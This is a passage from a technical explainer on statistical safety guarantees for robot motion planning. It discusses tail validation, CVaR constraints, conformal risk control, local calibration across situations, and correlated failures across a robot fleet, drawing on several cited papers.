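A fitted tail can be checked by counting how often held-out scores exceed its estimated quantiles. Pasche and colleagues did this for forecasts of the river Aare in Bern, with 10 years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. Their regions met the target coverage at every level from 80% to 99.99%. The check is convincing at 80%, where a correct region should miss 2,776 days, but weak at 99.99%, where it should miss only 1.4. If days are independent, a region that failed twice as often as allowed would still have a 23% chance of missing at most one day. Directly checking a failure rate of one in a million would again take millions of cases.

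Held-out data also can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. If the tracker malfunctions once in 100,000 encounters, a log of 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no malfunctions. Even if the fitted tail described ordinary errors perfectly, the robot would still fail ten times as often as a target of 10⁻⁶ allows. Ruling out such failures takes engineering knowledge, such as a limit on how fast people can run or the results of sensor-failure tests.

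### How bad the misses are

Two predictors of a pedestrian's position can have the same 95% error quantile but very different errors beyond it. Suppose 95% of each predictor's errors are below 0.8 metres. For predictor A, the remaining 5% average 0.9 metres and never exceed 1 metre. For predictor B, 4% average 0.9 metres and the last 1% average 5 metres. With enough data, conformal calibration gives both a radius of about 0.8 metres, so a robot that needs 0.5 metres of clearance stays 1.3 metres from the predicted position. The pedestrian is then always at least 0.3 metres away if the robot uses predictor A, but the robot could hit her if it uses predictor B.

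CVaR, the average loss in the worst δ fraction of cases, distinguishes the two. At δ = 0.05, the worst errors average 0.9 metres for A and

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.72 metres

for B. If all errors are towards the robot, a CVaR constraint requires distances of 1.4 and 2.22 metres. It still doesn't protect against B's 5-metre errors, because it limits only the average of the worst cases. Nor is distance always a good measure of harm. Once the robot has hit someone, the speed of the impact matters more than how wrong the prediction was, so a designer who cares about injuries should define the loss in terms of speed.

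Deo and Murthy compare the cost of meeting a CVaR constraint with that of meeting a chance constraint as δ approaches zero. With light tails, the extra cost of CVaR vanishes. If the probability of an outcome larger than x falls like x^(−γ) and costs grow in proportion to the outcome, CVaR multiplies the cost by 1/(1 − 1/γ), which is 1.5 for γ = 3. CVaR therefore adds noticeable cost mainly when the worst cases are much worse than the quantile.

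But CVaR is harder to certify than coverage because it depends on the size of errors that the log may not contain, as a Wasserstein radius does. A one-kilometre error that occurs once in 100,000 encounters adds 20 cm to the average of the worst 5%.

### Conformal control of severe losses

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) addresses this by assuming an upper limit B on the loss. It builds on conformal risk control, which bounds an average loss instead of the probability of a miss. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss to the calibration set, then enlarges the region until the average loss over all the cases is low enough.

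Eom and Ersal replace this plain average with a spectral risk measure, a weighted average in which a worse case never counts for less than a milder one. CVaR is an example, with a weight of 1/δ for the worst δ fraction of cases and zero for the rest. If the loss is the prediction error minus the margin, and the target is a CVaR of zero, their formula gives a margin of about

average of the worst δ fraction of recorded errors + B/(Kδ)

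This has the same form as the worst-case CVaR over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε = B/K. With B = 5 metres, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 5 cm. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it would be 5 kilometres, so bounding the loss doesn't remove the need for data on rare events.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data and a safety measure that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the prediction error. It also requires the true distribution of the loss, which determines the weights. Eom and Ersal estimate that distribution from 100 separate samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their planner. Using 1,000 samples instead made no meaningful difference in their tests.

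In the simulation, a vehicle had to avoid an obstacle moving towards it, using predictions that were wrong by half a metre along each axis. The table compares the paper's planner with one that estimated CVaR by sampling from the faulty predictor. Both planners considered the worst 10% of cases, and each had 1,000 runs.

| Result | Trusts the predictor | Conformal CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
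| Runs that broke the risk constraint | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Average planning time | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

The remaining 6% doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the risk on average over obstacle trajectories and not for each one.

This is good evidence for calibrating a biased predictor, but it doesn't test whether controlling CVaR is better than controlling coverage, because Eom and Ersal didn't include an ordinary conformal planner. The prediction errors also had light tails. In a second test with stationary obstacles, the conformal CVaR margin was 2.25 metres, and the error distribution they describe implies that an ordinary 95% region would have a radius of about 2.2 metres. Testing a predictor like B would be more informative.

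### Failures at night and in crowds

Good average coverage can hide failures in one kind of situation. If 20% of a robot's encounters happen at night, a prediction region with 95% coverage by day and 70% at night still has 90% coverage overall.

Ideally, the region would have 90% coverage in every situation x the robot might observe:

P(outcome in region | situation = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) cites a proof that no method can guarantee coverage in each specific situation from a finite number of samples, unless it returns a region that contains every possible outcome. The result assumes nothing about the distribution and applies when situations vary continuously, for example with the exact light level. Around any light level, there is a range so narrow that a log of pedestrian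 encounters almost certainly contains none within it. Pedestrians in that range could behave in any way without changing the log, so a region that is valid for every possible distribution has to allow for all possible behavior.

An ambiguity set built from pooled data has the same problem, because it describes the mixture of day and night. With this 80/20 split, the Wasserstein distance from the mixture to the night-time distribution is 0.8 times the distance between the day and night distributions. If errors are a metre larger on average at night, a ball around the mixture needs a radius of at least 80 cm to include the night-time distribution. Under the ε/δ rule, that radius means 8 metres of clearance at δ = 0.1. With a smaller ball, a plan that meets a 10% failure limit for the mixture could fail in up to half of night-time encounters.

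A planner can instead centre the ball on a prediction for the current situation. But if the log has little data on that situation, the designer can certify the radius only by assuming that people behave similarly in similar situations.

### Calibrating locally

A designer can make regions adapt to the situation by dividing each error by an estimate of the prediction's difficulty. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) lists several such estimates, including one from a second model trained to predict the error. With that estimate, the region grows at night if the second model predicts larger errors then, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all situations.

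Marques and Berenson guarantee coverage separately for each group of situations. Their method, LUCCa, starts from a model that predicts a robot's next state and an ellipse around it. LUCCa uses one part of the calibration data to train a decision tree, which divides the robot's states and actions into cells where the model is about equally accurate. It uses the rest to scale the ellipses in each cell separately. The prediction one step ahead then has the required coverage on average within each cell.

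LUCCa was tested on a simulated robot whose model was accurate except on slippery ground, where the robot moved and responded to controls 30% more strongly than predicted. The target coverage was 90%, and the robot made 30 runs in each of four environments.

| Environment | Collisions without calibration | Collisions with LUCCa |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30% | 0% |
| L-turn | 80% | 3% |
| Passage | 83% | 0% |
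| U-turn | 40% or 50% | 0% |

The U-turn entry is uncertain because the published collision and success rates for the uncalibrated planner add up to only 90%. LUCCa's robot collided once across all 120 runs. In some environments it took more steps to reach the goal than the uncalibrated planner did. In the passage it averaged 505 steps, compared with 367 in the uncalibrated planner's few successful runs.

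Marques and Berenson didn't test a single scaling factor for all situations, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from calibrating locally rather than from calibrating at all. For later steps, their guarantee needs a linear model and further assumptions about the controller. The planner looked only eight steps ahead because repeated scaling could make the regions so large that every path seemed unsafe. More recently, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* extended local calibration to account for what the robot sees around it.

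The number of cells can grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and a crowd, produce 1,024 combinations. At a risk level of 1% with 95% confidence in each cell, the designer would need 299 encounters per cell, or about 306,000 in total, and some combinations might almost never occur.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a driver warning system only on situations that turned out to be dangerous. If 1% of situations are dangerous, a system that never gives a warning is right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. The paper's guarantee limits the share of dangerous situations that get no warning. For a 5% limit, about 30 dangerous examples were enough in practice, and in many of the tests fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a false alarm.

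### One driver and a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues note that this guarantee may reassure an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet. It limits the probability of failure in each dangerous situation, but not the probability that many warnings fail together. Few drivers will face more than one collision, so it matters little to them whether other drivers' warnings fail along with theirs.

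Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has one encounter a day with a 1% probability of failure. If failures are independent, the company can expect about 100 a day, and seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose instead that one day in a hundred is foggy, and that every robot fails on that day and none fails on the other 99. Each encounter still has a 1% probability of failure, but the company has all 10,000 failures on the same day.

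Calibration-conditional coverage protects the company against an unrepresentative log, but not against the fog causing many robots to fail at once. In two real driving datasets, Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures, which is encouraging, but their theorem doesn't rule out correlated failures. A distributionally robust chance constraint on each encounter doesn't rule them out either, because it limits each robot's risk separately.

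A company running a robot fleet could treat each day of operation as one case and use the number of failures that day as the score. Setting a limit on daily failures that holds on 99% of days, with 95% confidence, would require at least 299 recorded days, regardless of fleet size. The days would also have to be independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful because foggy days often come in a row.
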